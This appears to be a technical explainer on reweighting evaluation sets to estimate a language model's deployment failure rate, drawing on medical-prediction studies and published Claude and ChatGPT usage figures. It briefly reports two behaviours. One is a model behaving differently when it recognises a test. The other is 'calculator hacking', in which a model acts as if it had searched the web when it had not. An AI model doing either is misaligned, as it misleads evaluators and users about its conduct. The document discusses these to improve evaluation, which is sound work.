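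The test can't be used for entropy balancing because entropy balancing uses all K + 1 parameters. The test also doesn't use the scores, so a formula can pass even when another formula that fits the same statistics gives a different failure rate.

Sheng and colleagues tried both methods on simulated data with one continuous and two yes-or-no features. The shared statistics were the average of each feature and the average square of the continuous feature. The outcome depended strongly on an interaction between two features, so the score was not linear. In two of the four scenarios, the shift also involved that interaction. The table gives their results for a yes-or-no outcome, with 1,000 records in the source sample and summaries of 1,000 target records. Coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

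| Shift between source and target | Unweighted error (points) | Entropy balancing error (points) | Entropy balancing coverage | Flexible model error (points) | Flexible model coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear in all shared features | −3.1 | 0.0 | 94.7% | 0.0 | 94.7% |
| Log-linear in one shared feature | +5.1 | 0.0 | 94.5% | 0.0 | 94.7% |
| Includes an interaction | −3.6 | −1.4 | 83.8% | 0.0 | 93.7% |
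| Includes a stronger interaction | −5.2 | −1.9 | 76.3% | 0.0 | 94.6% |

Entropy balancing still removed more than half of the error when both of its conditions failed. Larger samples didn't reduce the remaining error, and they narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value, so the intervals contained the true value less often. Under the stronger interaction, coverage was 88.0% with 500 source records and summaries of 250 target records, and 76.3% with the larger samples.

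The flexible model did better in these two scenarios because Sheng and colleagues gave it the correct formula, but its estimates varied more from one simulated sample to the next. When they gave it a wrong formula in further simulations, its errors were similar to those of entropy balancing.

They also applied both methods to breast cancer records from a US cancer registry. The source sample was 3,140 patients diagnosed in 2010, with median household incomes above $75,000. The target was 1,395 patients diagnosed in 2015, with median household incomes below $40,000. They wanted to estimate the target group's mortality over the first 24 months from summaries of tumor size, age, cancer stage and three receptor tests. The groups differed most in age, with 64.5% of the target patients aged 60 or over compared with 54.6% of the source patients. The registry recorded the target patients' survival,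 so the researchers could check the estimates.

Entropy balancing brought the estimated mortality closer to the actual mortality, but the two still differed. Sheng and colleagues then tried three formulas, each with a different interaction. The test rejected the formulas that included the interaction of tumor size with stage or with estrogen receptor status (p < 0.01 for both), but not the formula that included the interaction of tumor size with age (p = 0.26). The estimates from the formula with the age interaction were close to the actual mortality, which fell within the 95% confidence intervals.

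This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the test had only one degree of freedom. The gap that entropy balancing left may also have another cause. If poorer patients die more often than richer ones with the same recorded features, the covariate shift assumption fails, and a flexible formula could have compensated by luck.

### What breaks covariate shift for an AI model

A language model with fixed weights and settings has the same expected score on the same complete input, whoever sends it. The complete input includes the user's message, earlier turns, tool results and the *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The covariate shift assumption can fail because the recorded features leave out part of the input, because the tester doesn't reproduce deployment conditions, or because the developer changes the model.

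*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives several reasons why the relation between features and outcomes changes, including unrecorded factors, changes in user behavior and changes in measurement error. For example, evaluators rarely record whether a prompt looks like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from ordinary use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

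If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its failure rate on test prompts about coding won't apply to users' coding requests. Reweighting can't correct this when almost every test prompt looks like a test and few real prompts do, because the support condition then nearly fails for that feature.

Tools and settings can greatly change a model's score on identical test items. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a reasoning benchmark with the standard *harness*, the software that runs the model through a test, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes part of an earlier model's difficulty with the benchmark to a harness that discarded its reasoning, whereas ChatGPT keeps it.

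In the running example, suppose the search tool fails more often in production than in the evaluator's copy, which adds 4 percentage points to the failure rate of every prompt that involves tools. These prompts make up 30% of deployment, so the deployment failure rate rises by 30% × 4 = 1.2 points. If tool use and long conversations are unrelated, the rate rises from 3.84% to 5.04%. The reweighted estimate stays at 3.84%, even though the developer's figures are correct and the weights match them.

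Williams and colleagues compared this source of error with the error from a changed mix of inputs. They had a newer model write the next response in real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier release, and used the rate of misbehavior in those responses to forecast the newer model's rate after release. To isolate the effect of the test environment, they also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment. Those conversations had the right mix, so any remaining difference from the production rate came mainly from the environment.

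Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. With a perfect test environment, the largest error for any of the 20 kinds of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the production one, which they have since addressed.

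The result means that an evaluator could weight the inputs perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of 20 about a rare behavior. The mix of inputs may still matter a lot for an ordinary evaluation set. Williams and colleagues started from real conversations with a recent release, which were probably much closer to the new model's traffic than handwritten test prompts would be.

A product can also change while its model stays the same. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool on March 4, 2026, without affecting the model weights or the API. Anthropic reports that on April 16 it added a system prompt instruction to shorten answers. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool worse at coding, and the company withdrew it four days later. Its internal evaluations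 did not at first reproduce the problems users had reported. An outside evaluator testing the model through the API would have missed both changes.

Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between neighboring releases, although updates to the system prompt make this comparison hard to interpret. An evaluator therefore needs to know which period the shared statistics cover and which model version, system prompt and tools were in use then.

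### Methods that allow the relation to change

Some methods let the relation between features and outcomes change, but they need more information about the target population than an evaluator normally has.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) introduces *sparse joint shift*, in which the outcome and a few features may change together in any way, but the remaining features keep the same distribution among cases with the same outcome and the same values of those few features. The remaining features can then provide evidence of how the outcome has changed. For example, if a disease causes fever as often as before, more fever among older people suggests that more of them have the disease.

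In one test, Chen and colleagues used source data in which 40% of both older and younger people had COVID-19, and target data in which 80% of older and 50% of younger people had it. The prediction model's accuracy differed by 15.5 points between the two datasets. Their method estimated a difference of 16.7 points, while a method that assumed covariate shift estimated 1.58. They constructed this shift to fit their assumption, so real shifts are a better test. On three datasets divided by state or year, their method's typical error was 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 to 5.2 for the covariate-shift method.

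The method needs individual records from the target population, though not their outcomes. One version compares the joint shares of small groups of features, so detailed cross-tables might replace the individual records, but marginal shares would not be enough. The method also can't identify the shift if more than half of the features change. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) points out inconsistencies in the original algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

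A user might rephrase a request after a chatbot fails, which would leave a trace of the failure. An ordinary evaluation set has no users, so the evaluator couldn't learn from it how often failures lead to rephrasing.

The method in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) requires only counts and averages for subgroups of the target population. It assumes that the source and target populations differ at random, as if all possible cases were divided into many small regions and each region were randomly made more or less common. Both the mix of features and their relation to the outcome can then change. The differences in the reported averages show how strong the shift is, and therefore how far the unreported quantities may have moved.

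In the random shift model, the variance of a source average is roughly proportional to 1/n + δ², where n is the sample size and δ² measures the strength of the shift. Adding test items reduces only the first term. Zhang and Rothenhäusler found patterns consistent with random shift in sales data from different stores. The assumption fits an evaluation set less well, because test writers choose hard prompts deliberately.

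Other methods use outcomes from the target population. *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) models these outcomes as those of a clinical trial plus an unknown drift, and uses observational data from that population to account for the drift.

Morikawa and colleagues' data-adaptive integration method needs the outside source's average outcome but still assumes covariate shift. It estimates the average for the population from which the individual records were drawn, and here those records would be the evaluation set. A safeguard drops the outside information when using it appears to bias the estimate. In a simulation where both of the method's models were wrong, it still used the outside information in 30.9% of runs with 200 records and 0.1% of runs with 1,000.

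If a developer let the evaluator score a random sample of real inputs, the evaluator could estimate the deployment score directly. The evaluator could then use Cai and colleagues' method to explain why that score differed from the test average. The method reweights the test and deployment samples toward the kinds of input that are common in both, then compares their average scores. Any remaining difference suggests that the relation between features and scores has changed. The rest of the gap comes from the mix of inputs, including kinds that were rare or absent in the test.

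## How accurate has the method been where the truth was known?

A fair test of reweighting needs a target population with a known true score. Researchers have run such tests mostly on medical risk models and on text and image classifiers. Reweighting usually brought the estimate much closer to the true score. The errors were largest when the populations differed in a way that affected the score but that the matched statistics did not capture.

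The reweighted estimate's error is best judged against the plain average's error. In the running example, if 10% of deployment inputs have both features, the plain average is 3.1 points too high and the reweighted estimate is 0.56 points too low, so reweighting makes the error 82% smaller.

In all the tests below, the researchers computed the target statistics honestly or took them from published tables. The errors come from incomplete statistics, small samples and differences in measurement, so they don't show how far a developer could move the estimate on purpose.

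### Simulated patients

El-Hay and Yanover measured performance by the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC), which suits models that give each person a risk score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Statistics Views' *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* calls values below 0.6 poor and values above 0.8 quite good.

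The AUC compares pairs of people, so it isn't an average of individual scores. The weighted version counts each pair by the product of its two weights:

weighted AUC = Σ wᵢ wⱼ 1[sᵢ > sⱼ] / Σ wᵢ wⱼ,

where i runs over people with the condition, j runs over people without it, and s is the risk score. The term 1[sᵢ > sⱼ] is 1 when the person with the condition has the higher score and 0 otherwise.

El-Hay and Yanover simulated an "internal" population with complete records, which corresponds to the evaluation set, and an "external" one, which corresponds to deployment. Each person had ten features, a yes-or-no outcome and a hidden variable representing general health. They gave the method only the mean and variance of each feature in the external population, separately for people with and without the outcome, and no correlations between features. They then made those correlations differ more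 and more between the two populations, with 200 simulated models at each step. The table gives the averages for samples of 5,000 people.

| Change in correlations | Internal AUC | External AUC | Mean error of the estimate | Divergence from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 | 1.37 |
| Strong | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 | 4.04 |

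The internal AUC was about 0.11 too high in every row. Reweighting removed roughly 90% of that error when the correlations changed little and roughly 60% when they changed a lot.

These errors can be compared with how much the AUC of medical models changes in practice. Statistics Views reports that a single model's AUC typically varies by around 0.05 between settings. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of models for intensive care, found that the AUC was on average 0.037 lower at new hospitals, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. An error of 0.011 is small compared with these changes, but an error of 0.043 is about as large as the typical change, so an estimate that rough would help only where performance had shifted a great deal, as it had in the simulation.

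The last column of the table is the relative entropy, D, between the chosen weights and equal weights, which an evaluator can compute without knowing the true score. The effective sample size is at most n × exp(−D), which is about 3,300 of the 5,000 people when D is 0.41 but only 88 when D is 4.04. A high D is therefore a useful warning, though a low one doesn't rule out bias.

The simulation also broke the covariate shift assumption. Two features affected the outcome directly, and their coefficients fell from 1 to 0.2 and 0.8 in the external population. The estimates stayed accurate, probably because the statistics described people with and without the outcome separately, so the weights could depend on the outcome too. The closest equivalent for a language model would be separate usage figures for conversations that went well and conversations that went badly. To produce them, the developer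 would have to grade real conversations, and it would then already know the failure rate. An evaluator who has figures only about inputs can expect less protection against a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

### Real patients

El-Hay and Yanover next used British primary care records of people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease. They trained models to predict who would need intestinal surgery or die within three years. Among patients living in England, they set aside either the youngest or the oldest quarter as the external group. They left age out of the features so that it acted as a hidden cause of the difference.

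Complications occurred in 30.8% of the oldest quarter, compared with 8.1% of everyone else, and in 7.3% of the youngest quarter, compared with 16.1% of everyone else. El-Hay and Yanover tried a linear model and a tree-based model, each with 200 random divisions into training and test data. The estimated AUCs were close to the actual ones overall. The benefit of reweighting was clearest in the age split where the internal and external AUCs were far apart.

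They then treated the 9,469 patients in England as the internal group and those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as three external groups. The estimates were again much closer to the actual external AUCs than the internal AUC was. This test was easier in one respect, because complication rates ranged only from 13.8% to 16.2% across the four countries. Both colitis tests used a single database with one set of definitions. An evaluator and a developer who label prompts separately would not have that advantage.

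The test closest to an outside evaluator's position used existing stroke risk scores. El-Hay and Yanover had British records of women newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. For the other databases, they had only an earlier study's tables, which gave the share of patients in certain age bands, with various medical conditions, and with a history of smoking. The same study reported how well the scores had performed in each database, and those results served as the true values.

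For a score called ATRIA, the 95% confidence interval of the estimate overlapped the actual AUC in three of six databases. In two others it did not, but the estimate was closer to the actual AUC than the British AUC was. In the sixth, reweighting brought no improvement. Results were similar for two other scores, CHADS2 and Q-Stroke, and for women aged 65 or over.

The mix of patients may explain only part of these misses. British family doctors may record strokes poorly for patients who have died, so El-Hay and Yanover counted deaths as well as strokes in the British data. Reweighting can't correct for an outcome that is defined differently in the two places. They also had to adapt the definitions of kidney disease and former smoking. They dropped two further scores and two databases from the test because the published tables lacked the statistics they needed.

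### When matching too little makes the estimate worse

El-Hay, Reps and Yanover ran a larger test in 2023 within OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), a research network whose members store health records in a common format. In *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, they used five US databases with about 8.2 million records of people taking medication for major depression. They predicted who would have a first fracture, seizure, gastrointestinal bleed, or bout of diarrhea or insomnia within a year of diagnosis.

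For each outcome and each database, the researchers trained one model on age and sex alone and another on age, sex and 84 features of medical history. They then estimated each model's AUC in the other four databases, for a total of 100 comparisons for each kind of model. For most of the larger models, the estimate was closer to the true external AUC than the internal AUC was. For the age-and-sex models, some estimates were further from the true external AUC than the internal AUC was.

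The weights matched only the features that the model used. For the smaller models, the weighted sample therefore matched the target population in age and sex but could differ greatly from it in medical history, which explains why an adjustment might improve the estimate very little. An adjustment can even make the estimate worse when two differences between the populations have opposite effects and the weighting corrects only one of them.

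In the running example, suppose that 30% of deployment inputs involve tools, as before, but 80% belong to long conversations, and the two features are unrelated. The true failure rate is then 7.56%. The plain average of 7.5% is almost right because the lower share of tools and the higher share of long conversations nearly cancel out. An evaluator who knew only the share for tools would weight the prompts to match it and get 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.7%. This estimate is less accurate than the plain average because it corrects only one of two errors that had offset each other.

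El-Hay and colleagues also built in checks that can withhold an estimate. Before computing any weights, their software checks for signs of missing overlap. Afterwards it compares the weighted averages with the external ones and rejects the result if any *standardized difference* (the gap between the two averages divided by the feature's standard deviation) exceeds 0.1. A feature present in 20% of people has a standard deviation of 0.4, so its weighted share may be off by at most 4 percentage points.

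Such checks were necessary because some of the databases had little in common. People aged 65 or over made up 97.2% of the Medicare database but 0.7% of the database of commercially insured employees. To represent the Medicare patients, each older person in the commercial database would have to count about 140 times.

In some cases where the age-and-sex estimate was worse than no adjustment, the checks withheld the larger model's estimate. El-Hay and colleagues infer that the databases differed greatly in ways that age and sex alone could not reveal. More detailed statistics thus improve the estimate and also make it easier to notice when no good estimate is possible. However, the larger models probably look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the checks removed some of the hardest comparisons for them but not for the smaller models.

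Estimates of the *Brier score* were very accurate for both kinds of model. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. El-Hay and colleagues leave explaining this accuracy for later work. One likely reason is that all five outcomes were rare, affecting between 0.3% and 4.6% of patients. When an outcome has a small probability p and most predictions are close to p, the Brier score is close to p(1 − p) regardless of the patients' other features. If the weights matched the outcome rate, as they did in the group's earlier work, they would therefore get the Brier score nearly right. An evaluator of a language model can't count on this, because the outcome rate to match would be the deployment failure rate, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

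### Carrying a treatment effect to another population

Matching the shared statistics also made estimates worse in a test from causal research. Chen, Chen and Yu (2022), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information*, set out to estimate a treatment's average effect in a target population from averages for that population and individual records from elsewhere. This requires one adjustment to make the patients resemble the target population and another to make the treated patients resemble the untreated ones.

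The researchers used records of 6,361 intensive care patients with sepsis, about half of whom had received an ultrasound scan of the heart. The outcome was survival after 28 days. The records contained 17 variables, but the researchers pretended to know the target averages of only seven: age, sex, weight and four illnesses besides sepsis. They drew source and target groups that differed slightly or strongly, and in half the settings they also made the treated and untreated patients differ in severity of illness. They used an estimate from a separate sample of the target population, with full records, as the true effect. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points of survival, from 800 runs of each setting.

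| Method | Small shift | Small shift, unequal severity | Large shift | Large shift, unequal severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance treated and untreated, ignore the target | 3.35 | 4.99 | 4.32 | 6.46 |
| Match both groups to the seven target averages | 3.87 | 7.61 | 4.81 | 8.22 |
| Multiply the weights for the two adjustments | 3.18 | 4.19 | 4.86 | 5.27 |
| Match the target averages and balance other variables too | 3.09 | 3.30 | 4.30 | 4.24 |

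In every setting, matching the seven averages alone was worse than ignoring the target population. The averages didn't include severity of illness, so the treated and untreated groups could still differ in it. The best method, which Chen, Chen and Yu propose, matches the target's averages where they are available and makes the two groups match each other on the other variables.

An evaluator who runs one model on every test item has no treated and untreated groups, so this failure doesn't directly apply. It could arise when someone compares two models that different teams tested on different prompts. Weighting both sets to match the developer's figures would not make them equally difficult. The extra balancing step would help if both teams had recorded the same features.

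The accompanying simulations show that a missing statistic is sometimes harmless. Chen, Chen and Yu gave each simulated person five features and supplied the target averages of three. A fourth feature also differed between the populations, but it didn't influence the treatment's effect, and their method was still accurate. Similarly, an evaluator doesn't need the share of prompts written in lowercase if the model does as well on them as on other prompts.

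Chen, Chen and Yu considered valid confidence intervals an open problem, because part of the variance depends on individual records from the target. Sheng and colleagues have since computed intervals, but these are reliable only when their model of the shift is correct.

### Letting people choose the features

Accuracy depends heavily on which statistics the weights match, and *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) leaves that choice to the person testing the model. That person writes *slicing functions*, which are short yes-or-no rules about an input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". The program then weights the labeled test data so that its slices match those of the target data.

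The researchers had individual target inputs, without the correct answers. But when the slices have no labeling errors, their program solves the same dual problem as entropy balancing, and it uses only the target data's averages for the slices and for any linked pairs of slices. A developer could supply these averages without releasing any inputs.

In the simplest test, a model had to tell men from women in photographs of faces. It was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones. Only 1% of the test images were blurry, compared with 30% of the target images. Reweighting the test images to match the target's share of blurry images cut the average error in the estimated accuracy from 1.74 percentage points to 0.16. Three methods that weighted the images by many learned visual features did worse, with errors of 0.53 to 1.76 points. However, the researchers had created the shift themselves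 and knew exactly which statistic to match.

They did the same with a classifier of toxic online comments, where the shift was in which of eight identity groups the comments mentioned. The error fell from 1.62 points to 0.12. When they replaced the human labels with crude keyword rules, such as looking for "man" or "men", the error was 0.10 points. So rough labels can still give an accurate estimate if the same rules are used on both sets of data.

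A more realistic test used two existing datasets, SNLI and MNLI, so nobody had designed the shift to fit the slices. In both, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, but MNLI covers many more kinds of writing. Chen, Goel and colleagues defined nine slices by which of the three answers the model gave and how uncertain it was, not by the kind of writing. Across eight models, reweighting removed less than half of the average error in the estimated accuracy, which fell from 6.2 points to 3.6. The largest error fell from 15.6 points to 5.9.

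The researchers also estimated accuracy on HANS, a dataset built to catch models that assume a sentence follows from another because it reuses the same words. SNLI contains very few examples where this assumption fails, so they moved 1% of HANS into the test data to provide some overlap. They then added slices step by step.

| Slices matched | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Overlap in wording | 16.9 |
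| Also signs of contradiction, such as negation | 11.8 |
| Also sentence structure | 6.9 |
| Also the model's uncertainty | 5.9 |
| Also a classifier's guess at which dataset the example is from | 0.6 |

Weighting on the first slice alone raised the share of examples with overlapping words to the right level. But the second sentence follows from the first in 98.3% of those examples in SNLI and in only half of them in HANS. A developer's "coding" label could likewise cover very different mixtures of examples in the evaluation set and in deployment.

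The last row is the least relevant to an outside evaluator because the researchers needed individual examples from the target to train that classifier. A developer could train one and report only its average output, but would need the evaluator's test items to do so. Chen, Goel and colleagues had an advantage in the earlier rows too, because they could study the target data before they wrote their rules, while an evaluator has to work with whatever features the developer has decided to count.

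### Choosing the features by rule

Amoukou and colleagues replaced the user's judgment with a general rule. In their theory, weighted sums of the features must be able to reproduce any pattern of disagreement between two models of the kind under test. Matching the averages of such features removes the error if some model of that kind does well on both populations. This requirement on the features resembles the linear score from the previous section, but it covers a whole class of models instead of one.

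For decision trees, the full list would contain every region into which any tree could divide the inputs, which is far too many. Amoukou and colleagues instead approximate it by dividing each feature's range into ten bins and matching the share of cases in each bin. They do the same for the model's own predictions.

The bins for the predictions may matter a great deal, because each prediction depends on all the features at once. The distribution of predictions can therefore give some information about combinations of features that the shares for single features don't. The coding share in the running example helped in the same way.

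Amoukou and colleagues tested their method, Entropic Projection Alignment, on tables of census, credit and health data. They created 292 shifts by splitting the data on one feature at a time and leaving only a tenth of one part in the source. In a second set of tests, they also changed how common the outcome was, from 20% in the source to 50% in the target. They measured the model's error as the average gap between its predicted probability and the true label, given here in points out of 100. Without weighting, an evaluator's estimate of the target error would be off by the change in error from source to target.

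| Type of shift | Change in the model's error | Mean mistake, Entropic Projection Alignment | Mean mistake, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | Fell by 7.5 to 14.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Features only | Fell by up to 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Features only | Rose by up to 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Features only | Rose by 10.6 to 21.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Features and outcome | Rose by 8.2 to 14.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
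| Features and outcome | Rose by 14.6 to 20.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Features and outcome | Rose by 20.9 to 27.2 | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Features and outcome | Rose by 27.2 to 33.6 | 6.4 | 22.2 |

The comparison methods were a classifier that separates source from target, a method that matches the average of every feature, and two versions of the sparse joint shift method. Entropic Projection Alignment was slightly less accurate than the best of these in two rows of the table, but much more accurate than all of them where the model had deteriorated most.

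Results from the rival method that matches only averages show how much the choice of statistics matters. On the feature-only shifts that raised the model's error by up to 10.6 points, its estimates were off by 15.8 points on average, which is worse than making no adjustment. The statistics may not be the only cause, because Amoukou and colleagues also found that this method can produce unstable weights.

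They repeated the comparison with US census data from different states and years, where the shifts were natural. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When the model's error rose by 24 to 34 points, their estimate was off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16.3 for the best competing method. Their method detected 97.8% of harmful shifts, compared with 83.5% for the best competing method.

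As in Mandoline, Amoukou and colleagues had individual inputs from the target population, but their weights use only the share of cases in each bin. A developer could publish such shares for prompt length or the number of turns, and could run the model on real inputs to get the shares for the model's outputs. However, all these tests used tables with well-defined columns. Amoukou and colleagues leave text and images to future work, where someone would first have to decide what the columns should be.

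### Ranking several models

An estimate too inaccurate to report as a failure rate can still show which of several models is best. El-Hay and colleagues suggest using their method to compare candidate models and discard poor ones early. They expect that a real test on external data will eventually be unavoidable.

When the data shifted from SNLI to MNLI, reweighting ranked the eight models nearly correctly. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.786, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The only mistakes were among the top three models, whose true accuracies were within about one point of one another.

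Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, had less consistent results. They used pictures of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the source data, nearly all the birds appeared in their usual surroundings. The researchers ranked 120 models for five target sets with different combinations of birds and backgrounds. Their weights have the same exponential form as in entropy balancing but may also depend on the correct answer, and fitting them requires individual target images.

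When the target contained only birds in unusual surroundings, the plain source scores tended to rank the models in reverse order, with a correlation of −0.52, and reweighting raised the correlation to 0.75. Reweighting also clearly improved the ranking for two other targets and made almost no difference for a fourth. For the fifth, which contained both kinds of bird on land, it lowered the correlation from 0.81 to 0.42. The plain ranking was already good there, so the weights had little bias to remove and may mostly have added noise.

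## Could it be done today for a language model?

An outside evaluator could already try this for ordinary chatbot conversations. The method needs target statistics, a pool of prompts, and a set of labels that applies to both. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how people use Claude and ChatGPT, and the instructions their labeling software follows. The prompts could come from WildChat, a public dataset of a million real conversations. This would give a rough estimate of how often common failures occur. The evaluator would learn much less about failures that happen a few times in 100,000 responses, or about long tasks in which a model works with tools.

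### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples ran from November 13 to 20, 2025. The report sorts conversations into more than 3,000 work tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations. On Claude.ai, 46% of conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use. On the API, 74% were for work.

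Claude produces these figures by answering fixed questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation is for work, coursework or personal use. Anthropic publishes the questions along with the results. The researchers checked the answers against a human's judgments on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They mainly tested for "directional accuracy", which means that a higher figure for coursework should indicate more coursework, even if the exact level is wrong. Reweighting depends on the exact level, because the weighted test set has to contain 19% coursework.

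Claude also judges whether each conversation succeeded, and it rated 67% of those on Claude.ai and 49% of those on the API as successes. These rates are already a kind of deployment score, so an evaluator could ask Claude the same question about their own test conversations and check whether the reweighted success rate is near 67%. A large gap would suggest that the weights leave out something important. The API figure is harder to use this way because each record is a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a session, so Claude may be judging unfinished work.

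The samples leave out a good deal. The Claude.ai figures cover only the Free, Pro and Max plans. The API figures cover only traffic that reaches Anthropic directly and miss customers who use Claude through another cloud provider. Anthropic also drops any task with fewer than 15 observations, which is 0.0015% of a million conversations.

The published shares also pool all Claude models, while an evaluator usually tests one. In *Learning curves*, the March report, Anthropic (2026) found that paying users chose Opus, its most capable model class at the time, for 51% of their conversations, including 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Among these users, computer and mathematical tasks were therefore about 8% more common in Opus conversations than in conversations across all models, and educational tasks about 12% less common.

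Even a simple share can be ambiguous. One chapter of *Economic primitives* gives computer and mathematical tasks as 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records, while another gives 36% and 52%. The shares for education and office work differ between the chapters by similar proportions. This would happen if the second set of figures excluded records that fit no task. An evaluator would need to know whether it did, in order to exclude the same kinds of records from the test set.

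In its next report, Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples with continuous sampling. It now releases monthly figures for the API and for consumer conversations, which include sessions with Cowork, its agent for office work. It also labels what each conversation produced, using more than 30 categories. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. These labels are riskier to match than topics because they depend on the model as well as the request. If a model gives an explanation when the user wanted a document, the failure changes the label.

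### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI releases similar data for ChatGPT under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated on October 26, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use.

According to OpenAI's guide to the first version of the data, an AI classifier labels 100,000 messages a month from adult users. It assigns each message one of 24 topics, which OpenAI merges into seven groups before publication. Programming, data analysis and arithmetic all become "technical help", although a model's failure rates on the three could differ widely. The classifier also labels whether a message relates to work and whether the user is asking for information, asking for a task to be done, or just expressing something. It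 assigns US messages to one of 332 work activities, and OpenAI groups the rare ones as "Other".

OpenAI uses *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can infer much about any single message. The global figures are still fairly precise. Sampling error for a topic with a 20% share is about 0.13 percentage points, and OpenAI rounds to the nearest 0.1. Figures for one topic in one US state come from far fewer messages and are less reliable.

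Some of the 16 files in that first version let an evaluator calculate joint shares. For example, an evaluator can multiply the share of messages that relate to work by the share of work messages that concern writing to get the share of messages that are work-related writing. But no file combines topic with whether the user is asking, doing or expressing, so those joint shares are unknown. The files also don't report tool use or conversation length, the two features in the running example, so an evaluator who wanted those would have to ask for them.

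One developer's figures can't substitute for another's. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes an earlier OpenAI study in which programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. On Claude.ai, about a third of conversations involved computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding.

### How quickly the mix changes

The table shows how much some of these shares have changed. The Claude.ai figures compare November 2025 with February 2026, and the ChatGPT figures cover the period up to mid-2025.

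| Product | Type of use | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Claude.ai | Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Claude.ai | Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| ChatGPT | Writing | 36% | 24% |
| ChatGPT | Seeking information | 14% | 24% |

Anthropic gives several reasons for the changes on Claude.ai. Programmers were moving to Claude Code, its coding agent, whose use is counted as API traffic. Students in some countries were on winter break, and more casual users were signing up. Both samples ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday, so weekends don't explain the difference.

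The effect of a change in usage on a deployment score depends on how much failure rates differ between uses. If a model failed 12% of coursework requests and 2% of personal ones, moving 7% of all conversations from coursework to personal use would lower its overall failure rate by 0.7 percentage points, even though the model hadn't changed.

The mix also changes within a week. Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. New features can also shift the mix. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image generator in April.

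Published figures lag behind these changes. Anthropic's November figures came out eight weeks after the sample ended, and its February figures about six weeks after. Opus 4.5 was already available when the January report appeared, but the report described how people used Claude before that release. The problem is worse for an evaluator who wants to forecast a new model's failure rate, because the model has no users yet.

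### Labeling the test prompts the same way

A developer's report that 20% of messages concern coding means that its classifier labeled 20% of them as coding. The evaluator therefore has to run the same classifier on the test prompts. Otherwise the weights match two different quantities with the same name, as happened with unemployment claims in Skinner's example from the British Labour Force Survey.

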